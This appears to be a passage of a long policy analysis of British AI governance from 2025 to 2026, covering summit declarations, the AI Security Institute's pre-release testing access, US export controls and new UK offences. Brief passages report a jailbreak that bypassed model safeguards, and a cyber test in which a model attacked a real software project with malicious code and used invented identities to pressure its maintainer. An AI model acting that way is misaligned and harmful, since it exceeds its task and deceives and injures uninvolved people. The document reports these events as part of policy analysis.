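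If weakness on national security had been enough to stop Britain signing in Paris, it should also have stopped Britain signing in New Delhi. Britain's objection that the Paris text was unclear on global governance could still explain the difference, because the Indian text avoids the subject. It refers to national sovereignty and leaves out the United Nations bodies that the Paris signatories had supported. A government that disliked the Paris wording might reasonably have found this easier to accept.

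The New Delhi text does not contain the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", to which the Americans had reportedly objected. Britain took the same position as the United States on both declarations, declining the Paris one and endorsing the New Delhi one. Two cases cannot show that Britain followed the United States, but that explanation fits British conduct better than the complaint about national security does.

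Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February what he valued about the Indian summit, from which he had just returned (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He welcomed a shift from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards people's daily experience. He said he had discussed child safety and violence against women and girls with other governments, and he praised the Indian interest in small models that could run privately on the phones of people living in poverty. He called Bletchley a remarkable moment of British leadership, but also "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, compared with 250,000 at the Indian summit.

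This is somewhat at odds with what the government had said a year earlier. Britain had objected in Paris that the declaration avoided the harder questions, but the declaration already covered jobs, access and energy, the kind of everyday matters Narayan now thought summits should discuss. He did not say national security had become less important, and he cited the AI Security Institute's continuing work on risk. But he presented the move away from Bletchley's agenda as progress. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the use of frontier models in cyberattacks, one of Bletchley's main concerns, became an immediate problem for British officials.

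### Shared science in place of treaties

As the summit declarations lost substance, Britain put its effort into two projects that involved no rules. One is the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, which governments had agreed at Bletchley to support. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Britain provides the report's secretariat, and Narayan told the committee that he and Bengio had launched the latest edition together in India.

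The report gives governments that disagree about regulation a common account of the risks, and Britain gains influence by supporting work that others need. No government has to act on the report, however. Governments had expected its final version before the summit, but the Paris declaration does not mention it, and the signatories instead backed a scientific panel under the United Nations. Britain may have disliked a possible rival to a project it had sponsored, but ministers never gave that as a reason for refusing to sign.

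The other project is a network of national testing institutes. Leaders at Seoul announced their "shared ambition" to create it in May 2024. By then, the UK Government noted, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in founding institutes. Under the Seoul statement of intent, the institutes might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, build evaluations together and pool technical resources. This extends Britain's evaluation-first approach abroad. If two institutes use the same test, each can check the other's results, and a country without frontier developers can learn from a country that has access to their models.

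Such a network can move faster than a treaty, because testers can change a method within weeks while governments may take years to renegotiate a text. But its members share only what they choose, "as appropriate", and cooperation gives them no new power over developers. The Seoul thresholds could have connected this scientific work to decisions about particular models, so their disappearance in Paris mattered more to Britain's approach than its refusal to sign.

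Britain was open to treaties in principle, and under Starmer it signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. Narayan called the convention the first legally binding international agreement on AI grounded in human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He told the committee in February 2026 that he saw no significant obstacle to putting it into effect, though it would take a great deal of work. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, pointed out that eighteen months after Britain signed, neither it nor any other signatory had ratified the convention.

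## How far policy followed Washington

Britain took the same position as the United States on both the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which encouraged the view that Washington was setting British AI policy. People who hold that view may mean that ministers held back the frontier AI bill to avoid angering the Trump administration, that AISI can test the leading models only while the American government allows it, or that Britain copied American policy as a whole. The evidence is suggestive for the claim about the bill, strong for the claim about testing and weak for the claim that Britain copied American policy as a whole.

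### Did ministers delay the bill to please Washington?

The evidence that policy followed Washington comes mainly from a *Guardian* report from late February 2025. Citing Labour sources, the newspaper wrote that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with President Trump's administration. One source said that Trump's return had put the bill's future in doubt. According to the report, ministers were also reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

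Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, gave a different explanation for the delay, telling an MP in March that the government was still refining its proposals. In February, ministers had also denied that Britain was following the United States in Paris.

The trade talks of that spring make the *Guardian*'s account plausible. On 21 February Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations targeted American technology companies. Six days later Keir Starmer visited the White House, where he and Trump agreed to start work on an economic deal centred on advanced technology. Starmer told reporters that Britain, like America, wanted to seize the opportunities of AI instead of over-regulating it. In April Trump imposed a 10% tariff on most British goods and a higher one on cars, and in May the two governments agreed to reduce the rate on a fixed number of British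 cars. Nearly all the companies the frontier bill would have covered were American, and a law forcing them to hand over their models could have given Trump a reason to withhold the lower car tariff.

The order of events also fits this account, though not perfectly. A week before Trump took office, ministers promised a consultation for spring 2025, then missed the date. But on 6 November 2024, the day after Trump won the election, Peter Kyle had promised legislation within a year, so the election result alone did not change the government's public position. The bill was also already late by December, when a minister said the papers were waiting for attention.

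The government was still promising a bill after the *Guardian* reported the delay. On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether it would make testing before deployment compulsory, and Clark replied on 8 July that it "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver its manifesto commitment, according to Parallel Parliament. Ten days later she answered a similar question without mentioning legislation. By then Britain and the United States had agreed their first tariff deal. This timing fits poorly with the idea that ministers gave up the bill in February for the sake of that deal, because they kept promising it for more than four months and stopped when the most urgent talks were over.

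The two motives that the *Guardian*'s sources described are hard to separate. Fear of Trump would make ministers hesitate to regulate American AI companies, but so would wanting those companies to invest in Britain, whoever was president. Blaming Trump was also convenient for people in Labour who supported the bill and did not want to blame their own colleagues.

Britain kept its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces, although American officials had long objected to it. But the tax already raised hundreds of millions of pounds a year, whereas the AI bill was still only a proposal, and ministers could postpone it at no immediate cost to the Treasury.

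Fear of American retaliation probably helped to delay the narrow bill in early 2025. The only official statement that comes close to admitting this is a July 2025 letter in which Baroness Twycross wrote that any British law had to fit a broader global approach. Washington's influence explains less of the delay in the following year, when the copyright dispute and the government's growing satisfaction with voluntary testing also held up the bill.

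### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The memorandum of understanding covered AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology, and was not legally binding. The two countries said they would favour AI policies that supported innovation. Their testing institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, would work together towards best practice in measuring and setting standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most capable models, and exchange staff.

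These clauses gave AISI the endorsement of an American administration that had mocked AI safety. They also put testing in a commercial agreement, where AISI's work could be presented as help for industry. But the memorandum did not guarantee that American companies would show AISI their unreleased models, or that the American government would not object if they did.

The text also tied the deal, including its promise of scientific cooperation, to progress on the wider trade agreement. Washington suspended the deal in December 2025, and press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration over British food standards and the digital services tax.

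The institutes continued to work together despite the suspension, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But their good relations gave AISI little protection, because CAISI did not control American policy on sharing models. A different part of the US government changed that policy to AISI's disadvantage in September 2026.

### June 2026: Washington restricts Anthropic's models

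Starmer was still prime minister when the United States first cut off foreign access to leading models. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after American officials learned of a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says the controls barred all foreign nationals, including employees of American AI companies. Anthropic withdrew the models from the world market for several weeks.

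On 16 June, a peer told the House of Lords that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, and that American policy had gone from no regulation of AI to "100% control". Another peer defended the decision, arguing that officials had found a security flaw and used the law available to them. The minister who answered confirmed that nobody could use the models, even in the United States, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

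AISI had tested both models before their launch. A third peer said that AISI's testers had found ways around the safeguards, including one that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent such a launch. The minister answered that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies on the risks, and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with them.

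The episode does not fit a description of Britain as cautious and the United States as permissive. Britain had the better-funded testing institute and early access to the models, but no power to stop them. The Trump administration generally opposed AI regulation, yet it used export law to take the models off the market at short notice. British companies lost access because of a decision their own government had no part in.

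British ministers said little about the American export controls. The Lords minister told peers that the government was in touch with Washington, but that it was not for her to discuss the controls. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Some security specialists also objected in an open letter to the American commerce secretary and national cyber director. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports their argument that the controls took the best tools away from the people defending Western networks, while Chinese developers were only months behind.

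By 30 June the United States had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 could go on wider release, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). AISI still used Mythos 5 in cyber tests in July, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The June controls therefore did more lasting harm to Britain's ordinary users than to its testers, who apparently kept or quickly regained access that most foreign organisations lacked.

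Whitehall still took the threat seriously. In August, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, the *Financial Times* reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

### September 2026: AISI loses its early view

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and described it as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity. Both fields are closely related to the weapons and hacking risks that AISI was set up to study. Only American organisations received the model. Anthropic said that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access in the United States and abroad as quickly as possible.

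A British government source told the *Financial Times* that national security officials feared AISI might no longer get the most advanced models. Some suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed this when Minval Politika relayed the story. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the missing model in the Commons on 9 September. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham spoke generally about AI's dangers and benefits for national security.

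The Cabinet Office preferred to talk about a model that AISI had seen, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which its spokesperson said AISI had tested before public release only the previous week. In January, by contrast, Kanishka Narayan had refused to tell an MP whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, writing that the government did not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament). If the government names the models it has tested only when this helps its case, outsiders cannot judge how unusual it is for a company to refuse AISI access.

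#### The de Zoete letter

Parliament was already having trouble questioning AISI. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament in this way. His letter did not mention Mythos 5.1.

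In his letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged the missing model but defended AISI's position. He wrote that its "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the passage.

He argued that AISI does not need every model to understand what frontier AI can do. If several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, testing one model gives the government a fair idea of the others. This is reasonable for planning, since a hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs to know roughly how capable the attackers' tools are. It is less convincing on safeguards, which differ between companies, so AISI could not find a flaw in the protections around Mythos 5.1 by testing Astra. The argument would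 also fail if Washington asked every American developer to hold back at once.

#### The White House request

Two days after Burnham met Trump in New York, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, that the companies were American, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

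Washington asked to go first, and did not ask the companies to exclude AISI permanently. Whether AISI is excluded in practice depends on when the American review ends. AISI can still do useful work if the review ends a month before launch, but if it ends on launch day, AISI has missed its chance without being refused access.

The official's claim about existing policy also does not explain how AISI came to test Astra before its release earlier that month. Either American officials had already reviewed the model, OpenAI had not followed the policy, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

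Some commentators had played down the loss of pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and that the next launch would show whether it had become a policy. That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

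| Models | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test them before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Yes | The Next Web |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes | Westminster Brief |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Stan |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Mint |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | ITPro |

The companies appear to have changed their behaviour at the White House's request, without a new legal order. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a memorandum of understanding with AISI, but neither document obliged them to resist. They had also seen in June how quickly the government could impose binding controls, so a request soon afterwards would have been difficult to treat as optional.

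### October 2026: Washington changes its mind

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting Washington. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

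According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the *Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying. He may deserve the credit, but American policy was also changing for other reasons. Two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had previously dismissed compulsory safety rules. American officials may also have finished the reviews they wanted, and Anthropic had already said it was working to extend access abroad. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much each of these mattered.

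Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the interruption as 17 days, from the report of the request to the report of its reversal. By then, almost six weeks had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. The October reversal came too late for AISI to test the model before its release or to suggest changes to its safeguards before they were in use.

The working relationship with Anthropic survived. On 23 October AISI and the company published a joint review of an incident in July, when Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project during a cyber test. According to Kumari, the model submitted malicious code and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The two organisations' willingness to examine an embarrassing failure together in public supports the government's view that AISI's expertise is useful to developers.

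The favourable reading of the episode is therefore partly right. A testing body with little to offer might have found it harder to regain its place, and British diplomacy may well have shortened the interruption. But the change between September and October was in the American government's position. AISI needs a developer's consent to see a model, and since 2026 it has also needed Washington not to object.

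### Could a British law have kept access open?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. In November 2026 the Commons committee chaired by Byrne listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Whether such a law would have helped AISI in 2026 depends on the interruption.

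A British statute could have done little against the June export controls, which were binding American law. A company that broke them to satisfy AISI would have risked penalties in the United States. In any case, AISI had already tested the models.

The simplest compulsory scheme, which would make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Parliament could instead order any company that does business in Britain to submit all its frontier models for testing, wherever it sells them. Such a law would cover Mythos 5.1 on paper, but it would be a much bolder claim of authority over American companies and would invite the retaliation that ministers reportedly feared in 2025.

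The 22 September model launches are a better argument for legislation. Washington had made a request, and a company can answer a request by citing a legal duty elsewhere. If British law had required testing before sale, OpenAI and Anthropic could have finished the American review, then given the models to AISI before launching them in Britain. Customers would have waited longer, but the government would still have seen the models before their British release.

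The White House could have responded to a statute by turning its request into an order, as it had shown in June it could. But it would then have had to openly oppose an ally's law, straining relations somewhat, whereas in September it could exclude AISI with a private message to two companies. A statute would therefore have made American interference harder but not impossible. It would be most useful against Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

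Ministers preferred to reduce Britain's dependence by investing. In the June debate the government cited £1.6 billion for "sovereign" AI, comprising a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The minister said the aim was to control technologies that other countries could not do without, which would give Britain bargaining power. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, also wanted the state to train a British model, and argued that this would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars.

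Neither plan would solve AISI's problem soon. A British model would give public services an alternative if Washington cut them off again, but it would not help ministers learn what the newest American models could do. British chips would give the government bargaining power only if American companies came to rely on them, which could take years. The government has not said it would use that power to secure access for AISI.

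### Where London and Washington differed

Rishi Sunak set up Britain's approach in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and the United States was moving towards compulsory reporting by frontier developers, so it did not begin as an imitation of Trump's. Britain was then the more permissive of the two countries. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he brought American policy closer to Britain's, while Labour still officially planned to regulate more strictly. Much of the later resemblance came about because Washington changed direction and Labour did not carry out its plan.

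Britain imitated Washington most clearly in what ministers said or chose not to say. When Kyle renamed AISI, he promised that it would stay out of questions about free speech, an American preoccupation. The government, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris declaration, and it avoided publicly criticising the June export controls. These choices mattered diplomatically, but they changed little of AISI's research and did not bring it under American direction.

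The institutions remained quite different. The American testing body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is still a small fraction of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. However, the United States kept stronger means of acting on what its testing found.

The British government's treatment of Anthropic in the spring of 2026 also suggests that it was not simply following Washington. The company had refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration tried to punish it by designating it a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked the attempt. British officials, meanwhile, hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in the United Kingdom, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to its chief executive, Dario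 Amodei, suggesting a move to the city (City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*).

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would also work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, whose interest in AISI had grown after its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. She added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The plan gave Britain more partners, but none of the countries she named could replace American developers as a source of frontier models.

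After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He meant British regulation of online speech, which ministers had kept despite American criticism. There is no evidence that this was why AISI did not get the model, but the remark shows how easily a dispute over one kind of technology law could spread to another.

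Under Burnham, Britain and the United States also disagreed about international rules. At the United Nations in September 2026, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Business Standard reported the White House request that same week, so AISI's access to the models it needed to test came into doubt just as Burnham was offering it as a leading body for AI safety worldwide.

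## What Labour did ban, and its answer to calls for international red lines

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the frontier companies and a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes. Ministers postponed the regulation but carried out the ban. On 6 February 2026 they used the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* to bring into force the offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to create one. Labour then went further than its manifesto by banning the tools used to make such images.

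### The two offences

The first ban on tools concerns child sexual abuse. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model saved on a laptop as well as a website.

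Child sexual abuse images were already illegal, however people made them, but the AI models used to generate them were not. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders take ordinary image models, train them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The factsheet cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 in 2024. It also found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

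The second ban covers tools that generate fake intimate images, often called nudification apps. The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government was responding to an amendment from Baroness Bertin and acting on its own strategy on violence against women and girls. The Act defines this offence differently.

| | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images |
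|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator |
| Test of purpose | Someone made or adapted the thing to create such images | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defences | The accused had no cause to suspect what the thing was, or received it unasked and did not keep it for long | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown |
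| Maximum sentence | Five years in prison | Three years in prison |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Companies as well as individuals can commit both offences, and a director or manager who consented to the crime is guilty too. British nationals and companies can be prosecuted for what they do abroad. Internet providers that merely carry the material, or store it without knowing what it is, are exempt. Police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for their own work.

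Peter Kyle promoted the ban on child abuse tools at Munich in February 2025. Eighteen months later the Act still listed it as "prospective", meaning it had no legal effect yet, although the newer offence had taken effect two months after the Act passed. One possible reason for the delay is that professional model testers would need legal protection before possessing one of these tools became a crime.

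### Legal cover for testing

The existing law on abuse images conflicted with the government's reliance on testing. A developer that checked whether its model would produce such an image risked committing a crime if the model did so. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) told peers in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that companies could not lawfully test for this, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. The same problem affected tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

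The government announced a remedy in November 2025. Under the Act, a minister can make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution, attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it. The government first drafted the power to cover only child abuse images, then widened it to the other material. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted the power to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too. It took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection under it until ministers make the regulations and authorise them.

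The Act allows testers to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, and to test whether the technology can produce it. Under the ban on child abuse tools, evidence that someone made or adapted a tool for that purpose is evidence of a crime. If a technology is only found to be capable of producing the material, that is evidence of a fault, and the testing provisions do not require the developer to fix it or to run the tests at all. Even in this Act, then, Labour banned purpose-built tools but left general models to voluntary testing.

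### Chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes internet companies protect their users from illegal content. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the Act covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches several websites or databases for its answers, or generates pornography. In a second letter, in March 2026, Hanson and Levitt acknowledged that the law applied unevenly to chatbots and other generative AI services.

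The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations requiring AI services to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using the services to commit "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act 2023 treats most seriously. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported that the proposal would let ministers amend any provision of the 2023 Act for this purpose. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to 10% of their global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

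UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act requires chatbots such as xAI's Grok to protect users from illegal content. But a chatbot outside the 2023 Act has no new duty until ministers use their power. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers must either publish draft regulations or report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026.

The House of Lords voted on 18 March 2026 to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Osborne Clarke's summary of the finished Act includes the ministerial power but no such crime.

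This vote is the best evidence that Labour chose its approach deliberately. Peers had proposed a criminal ban based on what a general chatbot did, whatever its maker intended, but ministers wanted regulation instead. Most of the best-known chatbots are American, and in Paris JD Vance had warned foreign governments against tightening controls on American technology firms. Fear of Washington may have helped to delay the frontier bill, but Labour still took a regulatory power that could prove expensive for those firms.

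### Banning tools and limiting capabilities

Labour banned AI tools made or supplied to commit acts that were already crimes. It banned no general-purpose model for its capabilities or the risk it posed. According to the government's factsheet, the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images.

The distinction is harder to apply to a general model that can also produce images of child abuse. If a company releases an image model with ordinary filters and a user gets round them to create such an image, the user has committed the existing offence of making it. The company has probably not committed the new offence, because it made the model to draw pictures of all kinds. If someone else downloads the model and trains it on abuse images, that person has adapted it and is guilty under the new law. The original model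 remains legal, even if its developer could have made it harder to misuse.

The offence on fake intimate images could be riskier for companies. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes it as aimed at providers of software designed to strip clothes from images. A general chatbot that edits photographs, and will undress the people in them if asked, was not designed for that purpose. But a court would have to consider how a reasonable person would see all the circumstances, which might include advertisements that hinted at the feature or a decision to leave it running after hundreds of complaints.

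If the court decided that the company had supplied the chatbot for this use, the company would need to prove it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent images being made without consent. A company that had tested its safeguards and fixed the faults would have a much better defence. The offence therefore gives developers of general models a legal reason to test them, though only for one kind of misuse.

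Banning the specialised tool but not the general model preserves the general model's legitimate uses. It also spares most of the industry. Almost any capable model can do something criminal if a user tries hard enough, so a ban based on capability alone could outlaw most models. A ban based on purpose is also easier to write and enforce, because prosecutors can use the training images, the advertising or the customers as evidence.

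But this approach does not cover the dangers for which Britain created AISI. Parliament could ban a model trained specifically to design chemical weapons, in the same way as child abuse tools, but a frontier model that acquired the same ability as a by-product of general training would still be legal. A ban based on criminal purpose would not cover loss of control at all, because a system can act against its developer's wishes without anyone intending harm.

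The new chatbot power narrows this gap a little. Priority offences include terrorism, so regulations could require a chatbot company to reduce the risk that its product helps a terrorist. But the duty would apply to the service offered to the public, not to a model that a company was still training or using internally.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, that would make it act. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that DSIT did not set thresholds for risks that belonged to other departments. He said the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed those risks, but not whether any of them had set a threshold. DSIT's institute could therefore measure how much a model helped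 someone make a weapon, but DSIT had not set a level of help that would require the government to act.

EU legislators also provisionally agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Britain and the EU therefore differ mainly in how they treat frontier models, since the EU added its ban to a law that already placed duties on the developers of those models.

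### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, two months after taking office, Labour signed a framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The UK government's *FST letter on AI governance* notes that the United States and the EU signed alongside Britain, and says the convention will work with existing British law and reinforce it.

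The convention would require Britain to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain would also have to manage AI's risks, ensure transparency and accountability, and provide remedies for people harmed by AI. Article 16 comes closest to prohibition, because it requires each country to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each country decides this for itself, so the convention creates no shared red line.

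A country agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify, and the minister answered by listing the international bodies Britain worked with, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June, reminding Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, that the government had said "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" when it ratified. He also asked whether Britain should now champion binding international obligations.

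Lloyd gave no date. According to Hansard, she described the convention as "flexible", said it created no new human rights obligations, and pointed out that countries could implement it through sector regulators. This seems to commit the government to less than its earlier statement did. If Britain can comply through its current regulators, ratification should be fairly easy, and Narayan had told MPs in February that he saw no significant obstacle. Yet nearly two years after signing, Britain had still not ratified the convention, and ministers had not explained why.

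### Calls for red lines and a halt to superintelligence

Two international appeals in autumn 2025 asked for much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September as the United Nations General Assembly met, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits. A statement organised in October by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

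The British government is not known to have officially replied to either appeal by name, but ministers responded to the same ideas when MPs and peers asked about them that autumn and winter.

In a reply on 28 October to a question about compulsory testing of advanced AI and superintelligence before deployment, Narayan wrote that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament). A peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligence that threatened national security, and Lloyd replied in November that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament).

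Between 7 November and 17 December, two ministers used the same sentence in four of the replies. They said there is "considerable debate and uncertainty" about human-level AI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". In two of the December replies, one to an MP and one to a peer, ministers went on to describe AISI's work to build an evidence base. Ministers thus accepted that the danger might be real, but they did not say in these replies what evidence would persuade them to limit development.

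By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Lord Fairfax, who secured a Lords debate on the subject, said that superintelligence could cause human extinction and feared there might be only about five years to act, according to Hansard's *AI Systems Risks*.

On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligence. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records Lloyd's answer that AISI would help identify "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence" and that its findings would inform existing regulators. Hunt objected that there were "currently no barriers to the development" and urged ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Lloyd replied that the vast majority of AI should be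 regulated at the point of use.

Her reply did not address Hunt's question. If building superintelligence is itself dangerous, the danger arises before there is any use of it for a sector regulator to examine. Clement-Jones then asked about the consultation Labour had promised on frontier legislation, and Lloyd said the government did not speculate about future laws.

In the same debate Baroness Harding, a Conservative, criticised the government for depending on AISI. She recalled that in 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of human embryology, long before much of the science was possible. Harding worried that AISI was working out what AI does "rather than what it should do", and proposed a similar commission on superintelligence. Warnock's inquiry led to a law that bans researchers from growing human embryos beyond 14 days, so Britain has set a limit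 of this kind before. Lloyd answered that AISI studied the science of AI and its implications and published its findings. Those findings cannot settle Harding's question, because Parliament would still have to decide which abilities to allow even if AISI could measure them perfectly.

A week later, on 3 February, another minister said that Britain already had red lines. Lord Leong, whom Parallel Parliament identifies as speaking for the government, told peers that AISI put frontier models through "onerous testing" against "clear red lines", which covered models that copy themselves or deceive people. He said AISI had conducted more than 30 such tests in "the last couple of months". He may have confused two figures, since Narayan had written in October that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023.

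Leong used "red lines" to mean behaviours that AISI looks for, while the campaigners meant behaviours that no developer may allow. A developer can still release a model that crosses one of AISI's lines, and no law obliges the government to respond. Narayan had used the phrase differently in October, for certain regulations that would act as safeguards in the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products under supervision (Parallel Parliament).

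Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary". But when a peer asked whether Britain might follow California in making frontier developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release, he talked about investment in British AI and training in AI skills.

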